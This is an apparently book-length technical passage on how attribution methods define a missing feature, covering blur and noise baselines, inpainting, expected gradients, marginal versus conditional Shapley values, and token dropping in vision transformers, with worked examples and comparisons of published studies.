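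The search sometimes lowered the score without deleting the object. In one photograph of a pole, a flat-colour mask left the pole intact but added sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky. The score fell because these shapes disrupted the network's classification. Fong and Vedaldi found that flat colour and noise cause this problem more easily than blur because they create sharp contrasts. They used blur for most of their results and forced the masks to be smooth and coarse to prevent fine patterns.

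With those precautions, the masks led to claims that anyone could check by editing the picture. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask removed the spoon. Another method had highlighted the back bumper of a truck, but deleting a box around the bumper raised the truck score from 0.717 to 0.850.

Blur has its own weakness, which is that it removes fine detail but leaves large shapes visible. Suppose brightness rises and falls in regular waves, with λ pixels from one peak to the next. A Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies the contrast of the waves by exp(−2π²σ²/λ²). With σ = 10, waves 10 pixels long disappear almost completely, but waves 100 pixels long keep 82% of their contrast. Even with σ = 20, the longer waves keep 45%. This explains why the mountain remains visible after a blur, as Covert and colleagues noted it does.

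Mucsányi and colleagues point out that a person may still be able to identify even a small object after it has been blurred. If someone blurs out a flute, a viewer can guess from the musician's pose what the hands are holding. A classifier may not make that inference, and in Fong and Vedaldi's flute photograph the blur did suppress the score. So blur can destroy the information for the classifier, which is what the explanation is about, even when a person can still infer the object. But a low score on a few blurred photographs doesn't guarantee that the classifier ignores the information that remains in others.

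### Baselines made from damaged pictures

Fong and Vedaldi delete selected regions, whereas integrated gradients (IG) needs a whole picture as its baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes four alternatives to a constant colour:

| Baseline | Value of each baseline pixel | Assumption about absence | Depends on the original pixel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | Weighted average of the pixel and its neighbours | Fine detail is gone | Yes |
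| Uniform noise | Random draw from the whole valid range | Every value is equally possible, whatever the neighbours are | No |
| Gaussian noise | Original value plus random noise, kept within the valid range | The value is uncertain but probably near the original | Yes |
| Maximum distance | Black or white, whichever is further from the original | Absence is the greatest possible difference | Yes |

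The blurred baseline favours fine detail because blurring removes fine detail but leaves large shapes, such as mountains, mostly intact. IG scales each score by the difference between input and baseline. After a blur of width 10, that difference is only 18% of the original contrast for the 100-pixel waves but nearly all of it for the 10-pixel waves. A classifier that recognises a mountain by its broad outline could therefore produce a heatmap that emphasises the texture of the rocks.

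With the maximum-distance baseline, every pixel changes along the path. But the baseline is a photographic negative reduced to pure black and white, so inverting it recovers a crude version of the picture. For the two-pixel edge detector and its input (0, 1), this baseline is (1, 0), the same edge reversed. IG then gives each pixel a score of 0.5. These scores look reasonable, but they compare an edge with its opposite rather than with no edge. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* accepts the objection that such an image does not represent missing information.

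Gaussian noise centred on the photograph has a milder form of the same fault, since weak noise leaves the picture visible. Uniform noise is the only one of the four that meets the requirement for a subset function, which is that removed values do not affect the output. However, a random pixel may be close to the real one, which then receives almost no credit, so researchers usually average over many noise images.

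A picture can also look like pure noise and still encode the original. Some recent methods take an image generator that turns noise into photographs, run it backwards to find the noise that would produce a given photograph, and use that noise as the baseline. Running the generator forwards again approximately restores the photograph. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* tested whether this link matters by shuffling the noise baselines among photographs. Shuffling improved scores on a pixel-deletion test in every combination of dataset, classifier and generator.

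The same study then replaced the generator with random noise, drawing each value from a Gaussian centred on mid-grey and clipping it to the valid range. Clipping set about a third of the values to the darkest or brightest possible. A single noise image, with a straight path to the photograph, matched or beat the generator-based methods in all six pairings of dataset and classifier. This is evidence against using a generator, but the tests delete pixels, so they rely on some definition of absence.

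### Blur as the path

A blurred baseline does not keep fine detail out of the rest of the path. On a straight line, each blend is part blurred copy and part sharp original, so faint fine detail appears as soon as the path leaves the baseline. Blur IG, the method that Xu and colleagues introduced, brings the photograph gradually into focus instead. Let Lₛ be the photograph blurred to scale s. The score of pixel i is

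BlurIGᵢ(x) = ∫ [ ∂f(Lₛ) / ∂Lₛ,ᵢ ] × [ ∂Lₛ,ᵢ / ∂s ] ds, from s = s_max to s = 0

This is the general path-method formula for a curved path, so completeness still holds. The second bracket is the rate at which the pixel changes as the blur changes. Blurring spreads brightness the way heat spreads through a metal plate, following ∂L/∂s = ¼∇²L. The term ∇²L compares a pixel with its immediate surroundings, so credit goes to places where the picture has an edge or a spot at the current scale.

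Xu and colleagues argue mainly that a perturbation should only destroy features. If it adds any, a change in the output may come from something that was never in the photograph. They borrow a condition called causality from the theory of image scales, which says that as the blur increases, no bright peak may become brighter and no dark dip darker. Blurring a brightness profile shaped like x² + 1, which has one dip, makes the dip shallower. Fading the picture to black violates the condition because it makes the dip darker, though it adds no new dips. Mixing in noise violates it by creating new peaks and dips. The Gaussian blur is the only filter that satisfies causality among smoothing filters that treat all directions and scales alike and vary continuously with scale.

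The theorem concerns peaks and dips in brightness, so a blurred lemon may gain no new peaks and still look like something else to a classifier. Xu and colleagues checked this by recording the last wrong label the classifier gave before the right one. On the Blur IG path, the most common such label for lemons was "ping-pong ball". For 50 images in each of 100 classes, they measured the distance between this label and the true class in WordNet, a tree of word meanings. The average distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a noise baseline. Their test for whether the gap exceeded 0.25 was barely significant, with a statistic of 1.674 against a required 1.660.

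Xu and colleagues' most persuasive example is a container that the network classified as "eggnog". Blur IG highlighted the packaging label, while IG with a noise baseline highlighted the top of the container. The network classified similar containers without the label as "water jug", which supports the Blur IG heatmap. Across 9,684 ImageNet photographs, Blur IG matched human-drawn boxes around objects slightly better than IG with a black baseline, scoring 0.738 against 0.710, where 1 is perfect. But these boxes mark where people see the object, and the network's classification may depend on other parts of the image.

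Blur IG has a built-in baseline, although Xu and colleagues say that it eliminates the need for one. The user still has to set s_max high enough for the most blurred image to contain no information, and a picture blurred without limit becomes a flat colour. In the two-pixel edge detector, blurring narrows the gap between the pixels until both are mid-grey. Blur IG therefore gives each pixel 0.375, as IG does with a mid-grey baseline.

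The path also affects which features the heatmap emphasises. In a photograph of a baboon, Blur IG emphasised the outline of the head and limbs. IG with a black baseline emphasised the lighter areas, and IG with a greyscale copy of the photograph as the baseline emphasised the pink face and bottom. Each heatmap reflects the kind of information that the method destroyed, whether shape, brightness or colour. A greyscale baseline is therefore more useful than blur for testing whether the classifier relies on colour.

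*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* keeps the coarse-to-fine order but makes it independent of the choice of baseline. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to break the difference between the baseline and the photograph into layers. It then adds the largest layers first, to keep fine noise from causing erratic gradients early in the path. The paper notes that its mathematical argument for this order does not show that the scores are faithful to the model.

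### Filling the hole from its surroundings

Inpainting fills a region using only the pixels around it. The fill never depends on the removed values, so inpainting passes the subset-function test that blur fails.

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, used a simple version. They slide a window of 10 by 10 pixels across the photograph. At each position, they take a patch of 14 by 14 pixels around the window and use a multivariate normal distribution to model how the pixels in such patches vary together. They then draw ten fills for the window that fit the other 96 pixels of the patch, run the classifier on each and average the probabilities. The score of the window w is

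log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without w), where odds = p / (1 − p)

If filling the window lowers the probability of "saxophone" from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1 and the score is about 3.2. Each pixel receives the average score of all the windows that contain it.

A pixel now scores highly only if it affects the classifier's output and is hard to predict from its neighbours. Zintgraf and colleagues consider this an advantage, because fills taken at random from other photographs gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict. But suppose a classifier recognises goldfinches by their yellow breast. A window in the middle of the breast gets a yellow fill, the output hardly changes, and the breast scores low although the classifier depends on it.

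The method took 20 to 70 minutes per photograph, depending on the network. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) adds that a model of small patches does not account for the wider scene, and that the scene can change what a patch means.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, replaced the patch model with a neural network trained to complete pictures. Their method, FIDO, learns for every pixel a probability of keeping it. In its main version, it looks for the smallest set of original pixels that preserves the classifier's score once the generator has filled in the rest:

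altered image = z · x + (1 − z) · x̂, with x̂ drawn from the generator given the kept pixels

Here z is 1 for a kept pixel and 0 for a removed one. Chang and colleagues compared six fills: an average colour, blur, noise, the average of nearby pixels and two neural generators. The first three produced more stray marks in the heatmaps than the other three, and the stronger generator produced the fewest outside the hand-drawn boxes around the objects.

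In another comparison, they removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs, and the classifier gave the correct class a higher probability after the neural generators filled the gaps. They treat this as a sign of good fills, since random gaps should not erase the object. But good fills are a drawback when the aim is to remove the object. If the mask covers a goldfinch's head but leaves the body on its branch, a good generator will draw another head. The classifier's output then barely changes, so the head appears unimportant.

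Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's quality limits their method, and they expect the method to improve as generators do. Better generators will remove obvious flaws in the fills, but they will also be better at redrawing whatever the surroundings imply. Two generators trained on different photographs may also fill the same gap differently, so the heatmap depends on what the generator has learned as well as on the classifier.

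Recent work uses diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses one such model, Stable Diffusion, to replace the patches that a heatmap ranks highest, steering the fill towards the classifier's second-choice class. It tests only classes that Stable Diffusion can draw, since the model fails on some that differ only in fine details. It also replaces no more than half the image, because beyond that the model often just adds a second object. A fill steered towards another class is closer to a substitution than to an absence. Geiger and colleagues go further towards substitution with medical scans, comparing blurred and noise baselines with healthy versions generated by a diffusion model.

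### A natural-looking fill or a clean hole

Defenders of these methods can accept that they remove features imperfectly and reply that removing a region completely may mislead more. Covering it with a black rectangle passes the subset-function test but adds a new object with four sharp edges. Chang and colleagues argue that a classifier's behaviour is ill-defined on images unlike its training data, so explanations that rely on such images are unsatisfactory. Mucsányi and colleagues consider inpainting the most promising definition of missingness, partly because any fixed colour can carry information, as black does on a car and grey does on a house.

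The shapes in the sky support this reply, because the score fell there although the pole was still in the picture. The two kinds of error also tend to differ in direction. When a blur leaves a mountain visible or a generator redraws a head, the method usually underestimates that region's importance. A hole with sharp edges can push the output either way, so the user cannot tell whether a score is too high or too low. But generators sometimes add objects too, and blur does not look natural everywhere. Chang and colleagues group it with flat colour and noise as fills that are far from real photographs.

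How well the reply works depends on what the method is removing. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion to look for backdoor triggers, which are patterns that an attacker has trained a classifier to respond to. The method repaints one region at a time and checks whether the prediction changes. Nothing in the surrounding scene implies a trigger, so the generator is unlikely to redraw it. A goldfinch's head is much harder to remove, because the surrounding image implies that a head belongs there.

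## Absence as an average over possible values

Zintgraf and colleagues averaged over several fills for each gap, because many different patches could have been there. Their method suggests another definition of absence, in which a feature is missing when its value is unknown. A doctor who has no blood pressure reading for a patient considers the readings that patients have and how common each one is, rather than assuming that the pressure is zero. An attribution method can do the same by running the model with many possible values of the missing feature and averaging the outputs.

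Averaging over possible values replaces the choice of a single baseline with the choice of a distribution to draw the values from. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* acknowledges that this may only postpone the problem.

### From integrated gradients to expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) introduced expected gradients in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. The method averages integrated gradients (IG) over baselines from a distribution D, usually the training data:

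EGᵢ(x) = ∫ IGᵢ(x, x') p_D(x') dx'

Here IGᵢ(x, x') is the IG score with baseline x', and p_D(x') is the density of D at x', which makes common baselines count for more. Computing this directly is slow. With 200 baselines and 100 steps for each, one heatmap takes 20,000 gradients. Because the integral inside IG is itself an average over α, Erion and colleagues merged the two averages:

EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂f(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂xᵢ ], with x' drawn from D and α drawn uniformly from 0 to 1

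To estimate this, the software picks a random training example and a random α, computes the gradient at that one blend, and multiplies it by the difference between input and baseline. It repeats this k times and takes the average:

EGᵢ(x) ≈ (1/k) × Σ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂f(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂xᵢ, summed over k random pairs of x' and α

Take the two-pixel edge detector, f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁) · x₂, at the input (0, 1). Suppose the dataset contains only this picture and its reverse, (1, 0), in equal numbers. When the drawn baseline is (0, 1), it equals the input and both pixels score 0. When it is (1, 0), both pixels score α, which averages 0.5 along the path. Each pixel's expected gradient is therefore 0.25.

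The two scores add up to 0.5, which is the model's output for this input (1) minus its average output over the dataset (0.5). Completeness takes this form for expected gradients. Like IG, the method satisfies dummy, linearity, symmetry preservation and implementation invariance. But the scores depend on the make-up of the dataset. If 90% of the pictures were (0, 1), each pixel would score only 0.05 for the same model and input.

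Erion and colleagues needed a fast method so they could use attributions during training, for example to penalise an image model when neighbouring pixels have very different scores. One draw per training example was enough, since training averages over many examples. They also compared expected gradients with IG on 18 benchmarks that keep or remove features in synthetic data. Expected gradients did better on 17, mostly by small margins, such as 3.731 against 3.667. The benchmarks replace removed features with averages, resampled values or imputed values, so they also rely on particular definitions of absence.

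Random sampling adds error to a single heatmap. In the edge detector, one draw can give any score from 0 to 1, and the typical error after k draws is about 0.32/√k, or 0.014 for 500 draws. Ordinary IG with the single baseline (1, 0) and 500 evenly spaced steps is off by only 0.001, and expected gradients would need roughly 100,000 draws to match that. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports the same pattern for Inception V4, where the expected gradients scores were further from satisfying completeness than the IG scores after the same number of samples. The paper leaves open whether avoiding a fixed baseline colour justifies the larger error.

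### The link to SmoothGrad

The distribution D can be something other than the training data. If it is Gaussian noise centred on the photograph, expected gradients is close to the older method SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps of many copies of a photograph, each with different random noise added.

Write the noisy baseline as x' = x + ε, where ε is the noise. Then x − x' = −ε, and the blend x' + α(x − x') becomes x + (1 − α)ε, the photograph with weaker noise. The sampling formula turns into

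EGᵢ(x) ≈ −(1/k) × Σ εᵢ × ∂f(x + (1 − α)ε) / ∂xᵢ

The version of SmoothGrad that multiplies gradients by pixel values is

SGᵢ(x) ≈ (1/k) × Σ (xᵢ + εᵢ) × ∂f(x + ε) / ∂xᵢ

SmoothGrad and expected gradients both average gradients at noisy copies of the photograph. SmoothGrad always uses the full noise, while expected gradients also uses weaker noise. SmoothGrad multiplies the gradient by the noisy pixel value, and expected gradients multiplies it by the noise alone, with the sign reversed. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, which points out the similarity, prints the expected gradients formula without the minus sign. This would reverse the sign of every score, but the article's heatmaps would look the same because they plot absolute values.

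The different multipliers can produce very different scores, despite the similar formulas. In a linear model with weights wᵢ, SmoothGrad gives feature i a score of wᵢxᵢ on average, while expected gradients gives every feature zero because the positive and negative noise cancel out. The average baseline is the photograph itself, so there is no difference in output to attribute.

The article uses the link to suggest why SmoothGrad's heatmaps look smooth. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a network can rely on one of them and ignore the rest. Independent noise breaks this similarity, so the network can no longer get the same information from a single pixel. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it raises the question of whether the values that replace missing features should be consistent with the remaining features.

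### Marginal and conditional averaging

Shapley methods face this question directly, because they have to define v(S), the value when only the features in S are present. Suppose a health model uses height and weight, and we know that a patient weighs 120 kg but treat the height as missing. Marginal averaging fills in the heights of randomly chosen patients, whatever they weigh. Conditional averaging uses the heights of patients who weigh about 120 kg, who tend to be taller:

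- Marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S ; X_{N∖S}) ]
- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S ; X_{N∖S}) | X_S = x_S ]

In both formulas, X is a random example from the data. The features in S keep their actual values, x_S, and the others take theirs from X. The condition after the vertical bar restricts the average to examples that match the input on the features in S. Some researchers call the two versions interventional and observational, and others call them off-manifold and on-manifold. Both pass the removal test that Covert and colleagues proposed, since neither uses the original values of the missing features. If the features are independent, the two versions are identical.

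Marginal averaging gives the same scores as running Baseline Shapley with many random baselines and averaging the results, a method Sundararajan and Najmi call Random Baseline Shapley. This makes it the Shapley counterpart of expected gradients. The values of the missing features all come from the same example, so marginal averaging preserves the dependence among them but not their dependence on the known features.

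Some methods draw each missing feature separately, which breaks the links between features. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with f = x₁ · x₂ and data split equally between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The average output is 0.5 when both values come from the same example and 0.25 when they are drawn separately. The output at (1, 1) is 1, so the scores there add up to 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

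### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

Conditional averaging can give credit to a feature that has no effect on the model's output. For example, the model g(x₁, x₂) = x₂ depends only on the right pixel. The input is (0, 1), and the data is again split equally between (0, 1) and (1, 0), so one pixel is always black and the other white.

| Known pixels | Marginal value | Conditional value |
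|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Right only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of left pixel** | **0** | **0.25** |
| **Score of right pixel** | **0.5** | **0.25** |

The versions differ only when the left pixel alone is known. Marginal averaging fills in black or white for the right pixel with equal probability. Conditional averaging fills in white, because a black left pixel always comes with a white right pixel, so the output must be 1. Under conditional averaging, the left pixel therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. Its average is 0.25, which is half of the total credit, even though the model never reads it.

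Sundararajan and Najmi give a more extreme case. Their model computes y² and ignores a second variable, x. Almost all of the data is split equally between (x, y) = (1, 1) and (1, 2), where the outputs are 1 and 4, and a tiny fraction is at (5, 5), where the output is 25. The average output is about 2.5, so explaining the output at (5, 5) means dividing about 22.5 between the two variables. With conditional averaging, fixing either variable at 5 identifies the point, so whichever is fixed first gets all 22.5. Averaged over the two orders, each variable gets 11.25. Marginal averaging gives x nothing and y the full 22.5.

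Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model trained on records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress within a year. The model used only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional averaging also gave credit to the seven unused features, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

Part of the trouble came from estimating the conditional average by looking for patients who matched on the known features. Precise measurements rarely repeat, and if every value in a patient's record is unique, the first known feature identifies the patient and all ten features get equal scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data was enough to cause this. Counting near matches helped, but the scores then depended on how near a match had to be. A better estimate would fix this problem, but it would not change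 the example with g, where the conditional values are exact.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* why Shapley's fairness conditions do not rule this out. Under the dummy condition, a player who never adds anything gets nothing. This condition applies to the game v rather than to the model. In the conditional game, the left pixel does add something, because learning its value changes what we expect the right pixel's value to be, so it can get credit without violating the condition even though the model ignores it.

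Sundararajan and Najmi also argue that conditional averaging breaks linearity, but this objection is weaker. In their example, y receives a score of 22.5 for the model y², 0 for the model x, and 13.25 for the sum of the two models. They get the first two scores by leaving the unused variable out of the game. With both variables in every game, y receives 11.25, 2 and 13.25, and the first two scores add up to the third. Conditional scores therefore depend on which features are included in the game, even when the model doesn't use the added ones.

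### Explaining the model or the data

Lundberg and Lee defined absence in SHAP by conditional averaging. Their software approximated this with marginal averaging because conditional distributions are hard to estimate. Other researchers then tried to bring the software closer to the definition, but Janzing and colleagues argue that the definition is wrong and that marginal averaging is correct.

Their argument is causal. They distinguish a patient's real blood pressure from the number that goes into the model. In the patient, blood pressure is related to age and weight. In the computer, the three numbers are separate inputs, and together they determine the output. To measure the effect of an input, we set it to a value and leave the other inputs alone, so those keep their usual distribution. In the notation that Judea Pearl developed for interventions, where "do" means setting a value instead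 of merely observing it,

E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S ; X_{N∖S}) ]

The right-hand side is marginal averaging. The argument rests only on the fact that a model's inputs cause its output, so we don't need to know how age affects blood pressure.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, taking the correct score to be the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. Marginal averaging came much closer to this score than conditional averaging did. This result was almost guaranteed, because marginal averaging computes exactly that formula for a linear model. Their causal argument is better support for their position.

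Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional averaging in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Marginal averaging combines parts of unrelated examples, and a model's output on these combinations may be arbitrary because the model wasn't trained on anything like them. To show that this leads to wrong explanations, they made a dataset of 10,000 points with 20 features. In a normal point, all the features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% that are outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. They trained a detector that identified every outlier, and counted an explanation as correct if those five features had the five highest scores.

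Marginal averaging got a quarter of the explanations wrong when the readings had little noise, and two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional averaging made far fewer errors. If a normal point has readings near 0 and marginal averaging fills in the missing ones from a point with readings near 1, the combined point looks like an outlier. The test somewhat favours conditional averaging, because the correct answer comes from how the data was made and not from inspecting the detector. Even so, marginal averaging breaks relationships between features, which makes it hard to use for explaining a detector designed to detect such breaks.

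In their other main experiment, on discrimination, Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the entry for sex changed. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of people. Marginal averaging gave sex a score of zero in the new network, while conditional averaging gave it similar scores in both networks. They conclude that marginal averaging can hide a bias, since a network can infer sex from the other features.

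Sundararajan and Najmi draw the opposite lesson from the same property. If a model doesn't use a protected feature, conditional averaging may still give that feature credit and lead an auditor to accuse the model wrongly. Marginal averaging tests whether changing the entry for sex would change the prediction, whereas conditional averaging measures whether learning a person's sex changes the prediction we expect. Conditional averaging can't show whether the model reconstructs sex from other entries or relies on something like occupation that happens to differ between men and women.

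Frye and colleagues also prove that if f(x) equals the true probability of a label y, then under conditional averaging v(S) equals p(y | x_S), the probability of the label given only the known features. They checked this on survey data, using ten yes-or-no answers about drug use to predict whether people had taken LSD. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of answers and measured how much accuracy each answer added. The results agreed with the conditional scores of a single model. Conditional averaging is therefore useful for finding which features are informative, but it would give any two accurate models nearly the same explanation, even if they relied on different features.

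### Does the purpose settle it?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each version suits a different purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to, so the explanation should be true to the model. A biologist who trains a model to find the genes behind a disease wants to learn about the disease rather than the model, so the explanation should be true to the data.

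For the loan case, they trained a model on records from the lending site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by their scores. They then set the highest-ranked features to their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional ranking. For the gene case, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking found more of those 40 genes than the marginal ranking did.

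Both results are less decisive than they look. The loan test moved features to their average and measured how much the output changed. Marginal scores measure the same thing in a linear model, and the loan model was linear apart from a final conversion to probabilities. In the gene case, the marginal ranking had failed because the model picked one gene from each group of similar genes and ignored the rest. When Chen and colleagues switched to a type of model that spreads its weights across similar genes, marginal averaging found about as many of the 40. Training that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours. Anyone who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to change the model than the definition of absence. Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model for most uses of explanations.

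Some users want to know what would happen if they changed something in the world. An applicant who gets a better job will probably also have a higher income, so holding income fixed would be misleading. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) therefore lets the missing features vary with the known ones, but only where the known ones cause them. For a linear model with two features, the result equals marginal averaging if the features only share a common cause, and conditional averaging if each influences the other. This approach needs a causal diagram of the features. Pixels in a photograph share causes, such as the object and the light, but do not cause one another, so the same reasoning would favour marginal averaging for images.

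*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy" and computes both versions for four prediction tasks on US census data.

### Better estimates and other distributions

The available software often determines whether people use marginal or conditional scores. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) note in *shapr* that almost all other Shapley packages compute only marginal scores, because these are much simpler to calculate. Their package offers two ways to estimate conditional scores. One models how the missing features are distributed given the known features, draws samples from that model and averages the outputs. The other trains a regression model to predict f(x) from the known features alone, which works because the conditional average is the prediction with the smallest mean squared error.

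Frye and colleagues compared how well similar approaches could predict a handwritten-digit classifier's output from some of the pixels. The mean squared error was 0.045 for marginal splices, 0.026 for a generative model that filled in the missing pixels, and 0.012 for a network trained to predict the output directly. That network also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generative approach.

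An accurate conditional distribution can still give misleading scores. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, Lu (2025) gives the example of the film review "plot is fun but confusing", which a language model classified as negative. Conditional sampling replaced missing words with plausible ones. The phrase "practice is fun but brief" scored 0.51 for negative sentiment, while "plot is fun but brief" scored only 0.03. "Plot" therefore seems to make the review much less negative, but only because "practice" happened to push the score up. Marginal sampling also misranked words in this review. Lu proposes that knowing a replacement should not change the probability of any label. This applies the idea of a neutral input to each replacement word.

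*Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) combines neutrality with averaging. It treats fixed baselines and expected gradients as members of one family of methods that average IG over a reference distribution Q. The scores always add up to f(x) − E_Q[f(x')], the model's output at x minus its average output over Q.

| Method | Reference distribution Q | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|
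| IG with a fixed baseline | One chosen input | f(x) minus the output at that input |
| IG with the average input | The average of the data | f(x) minus the output at the average |
| Expected gradients | All the data | f(x) minus the average output |
| Canonical integrated gradients | Data with a neutral prediction | f(x) minus the neutral prediction |

Hentschel defines the neutral prediction as the best guess without any information about the case. For house prices, this is the average price, and for a classifier, it is the frequency of each class. His method gives more weight to training examples whose predictions are closer to neutral, then adjusts the weights so that the weighted average prediction is exactly neutral. All the baselines are real examples, so the method does not have to model how the features depend on one another. It also tends to need fewer samples than expected gradients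 because its baselines are more alike.

House prices vary smoothly, so many houses have predicted prices near the average. A classifier trained on equal numbers of photographs from 1,000 classes has a neutral prediction of 0.1% for every class, but an accurate classifier will rarely predict this for a real photograph. In the two-picture dataset, the edge detector outputs only 0 or 1, so both pictures are equally far from its neutral prediction of 0.5. The method therefore weights them equally and gives the same scores as expected gradients.

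### What does an average over unrelated photographs mean?

Averaging over patients makes sense for blood pressure because every reading measures the same thing, but the same pixel position may show a goldfinch's wing in one photograph and a truck's tyre in another. Replacing the wing pixel with the tyre pixel does not represent uncertainty about the wing, since anyone who can see the rest of the bird knows that the pixel isn't part of a tyre.

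With expected gradients, a blend at α = 0.3 looks like a double exposure of 30% goldfinch and 70% truck. A Shapley calculation with marginal averaging instead scatters goldfinch pixels across the truck. The average over thousands of such mixtures is well defined, but the comparison it represents is hard to describe in plain words.

A defender of expected gradients can reply that the photographs only have to be neutral as a group. A single photograph of a truck would leave traces in the heatmap, but these should largely average out across thousands of unrelated photographs. If goldfinches make up one photograph in 1,000, an accurate classifier gives "goldfinch" an average probability of about 0.1%, so the scores add up to almost the whole prediction. This reply works less well for datasets with few classes. If half the scans in a hospital's collection show a disease, half the comparisons for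 a diseased scan are with other diseased scans, and the scores add up to only about half the prediction.

Conditional averaging fits the idea of uncertainty better, because the visible part of a photograph limits what the missing part could be. Frye and colleagues found that on handwritten digits it produced heatmaps with clearly visible strokes, while marginal averaging produced fainter, more spread-out ones. For larger pictures, it requires a generator that can complete a photograph from any subset of its pixels. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) suggest diffusion models for this in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, but leave it to future work. The computation would be heavy, since even with a fixed baseline and no generator, adding the pixels of one photograph in a single random order took them almost 12 minutes on a standard image network. They also warn that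 conditional baselines may give credit to pixels that the network does not use.

This is a serious drawback for photographs. Suppose goldfinches in the training pictures usually sit on thistles, and a classifier uses only the bird's pixels. When the thistle is visible and the bird is missing, a good generator will often draw a goldfinch, which raises the "goldfinch" score. The thistle then receives credit, just as the unused left pixel did. People often use heatmaps to find out whether a classifier relies on the object or on its background, and conditional averaging makes this harder to tell when the two usually appear together.

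Enouen and Liu (2025) prefer conditional averaging but question in *INSTASHAP* whether its scores can explain image models at all. They prove that Shapley scores cannot distinguish features that matter only in combination from features that repeat the same information, such as the bird and the thistle. As a check, they suggest training an additive model, which computes a separate function of each feature and adds the results. If it matches the original model's accuracy, they consider the Shapley scores generally trustworthy. On a bird classification task, the additive model was far less accurate than the original.

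## Absence as a state the model itself defines

Black pixels, blur, inpainting and averaging all replace a missing feature with a value, which the model processes like any other input. Some researchers instead use the model itself to define absence. One approach is to use or train a model that can run with part of its input left out. Another is to keep replacement values but choose them based on the model's behavior, looking for the value at which a feature stops having an effect.

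### Black patches and crossword puzzles

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) compared two classifiers on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and so needs a complete grid of pixels. ViT-S, a small vision transformer, cuts the picture into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its layers then pass information between tokens through attention, which computes weighted averages over them.

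Attention averages over tokens, and an average can include any number of items, so a user can delete some tokens before the attention layers and the network will run on the rest. Jain and colleagues call this dropping tokens. For the ResNet, they had to black out the image patches instead.

With parts of a photograph of a flatworm removed, the ResNet predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. The ViT either kept its prediction of "flatworm" or changed it to "sea slug".

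The same thing happened across the dataset. With half of each picture removed at random, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the ViT's remained spread almost evenly over all classes. The ResNet's predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant patches were removed first, so lost evidence was probably not the main cause. Once a quarter of the picture was black, its new predictions mostly had little relation to the original ones. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias, because the model responds to the filling when it should respond to what is left of the picture.

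Other fills did not solve the problem. The dataset's average colour, a random colour and random pixels all gave results close to those for black. Blur caused less bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly identify fully blurred pictures.

Missingness bias affects any attribution method that relies on such fills. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight baseline colours, made by turning red, green and blue fully on or off, and measured how much the top-ranked patches agreed between each pair of colours. For the ResNet, they agreed little more than random rankings would. The ViT's rankings were identical for all eight colours because dropping a token involves no colour. This shows that token dropping avoids an arbitrary choice of colour, but not that its rankings are right.

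The ablation test gives stronger evidence. Jain and colleagues removed the top-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed. They used four rankings for each network: its own LIME ranking, one from a copy trained from a different random start, one from the other type of network, and a random one. The ResNet's predictions changed at about the same rate under all four. The ViT's predictions changed fastest under its own ranking and second fastest under the copy's, while the ResNet's ranking and the random one had little effect.

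They then retrained both networks with half the patches removed from the training pictures. The retrained ResNet kept its predictions for much longer, and its own LIME ranking now beat the other three. The ViT hardly changed. Jain and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks need this retraining but vision transformers do not.

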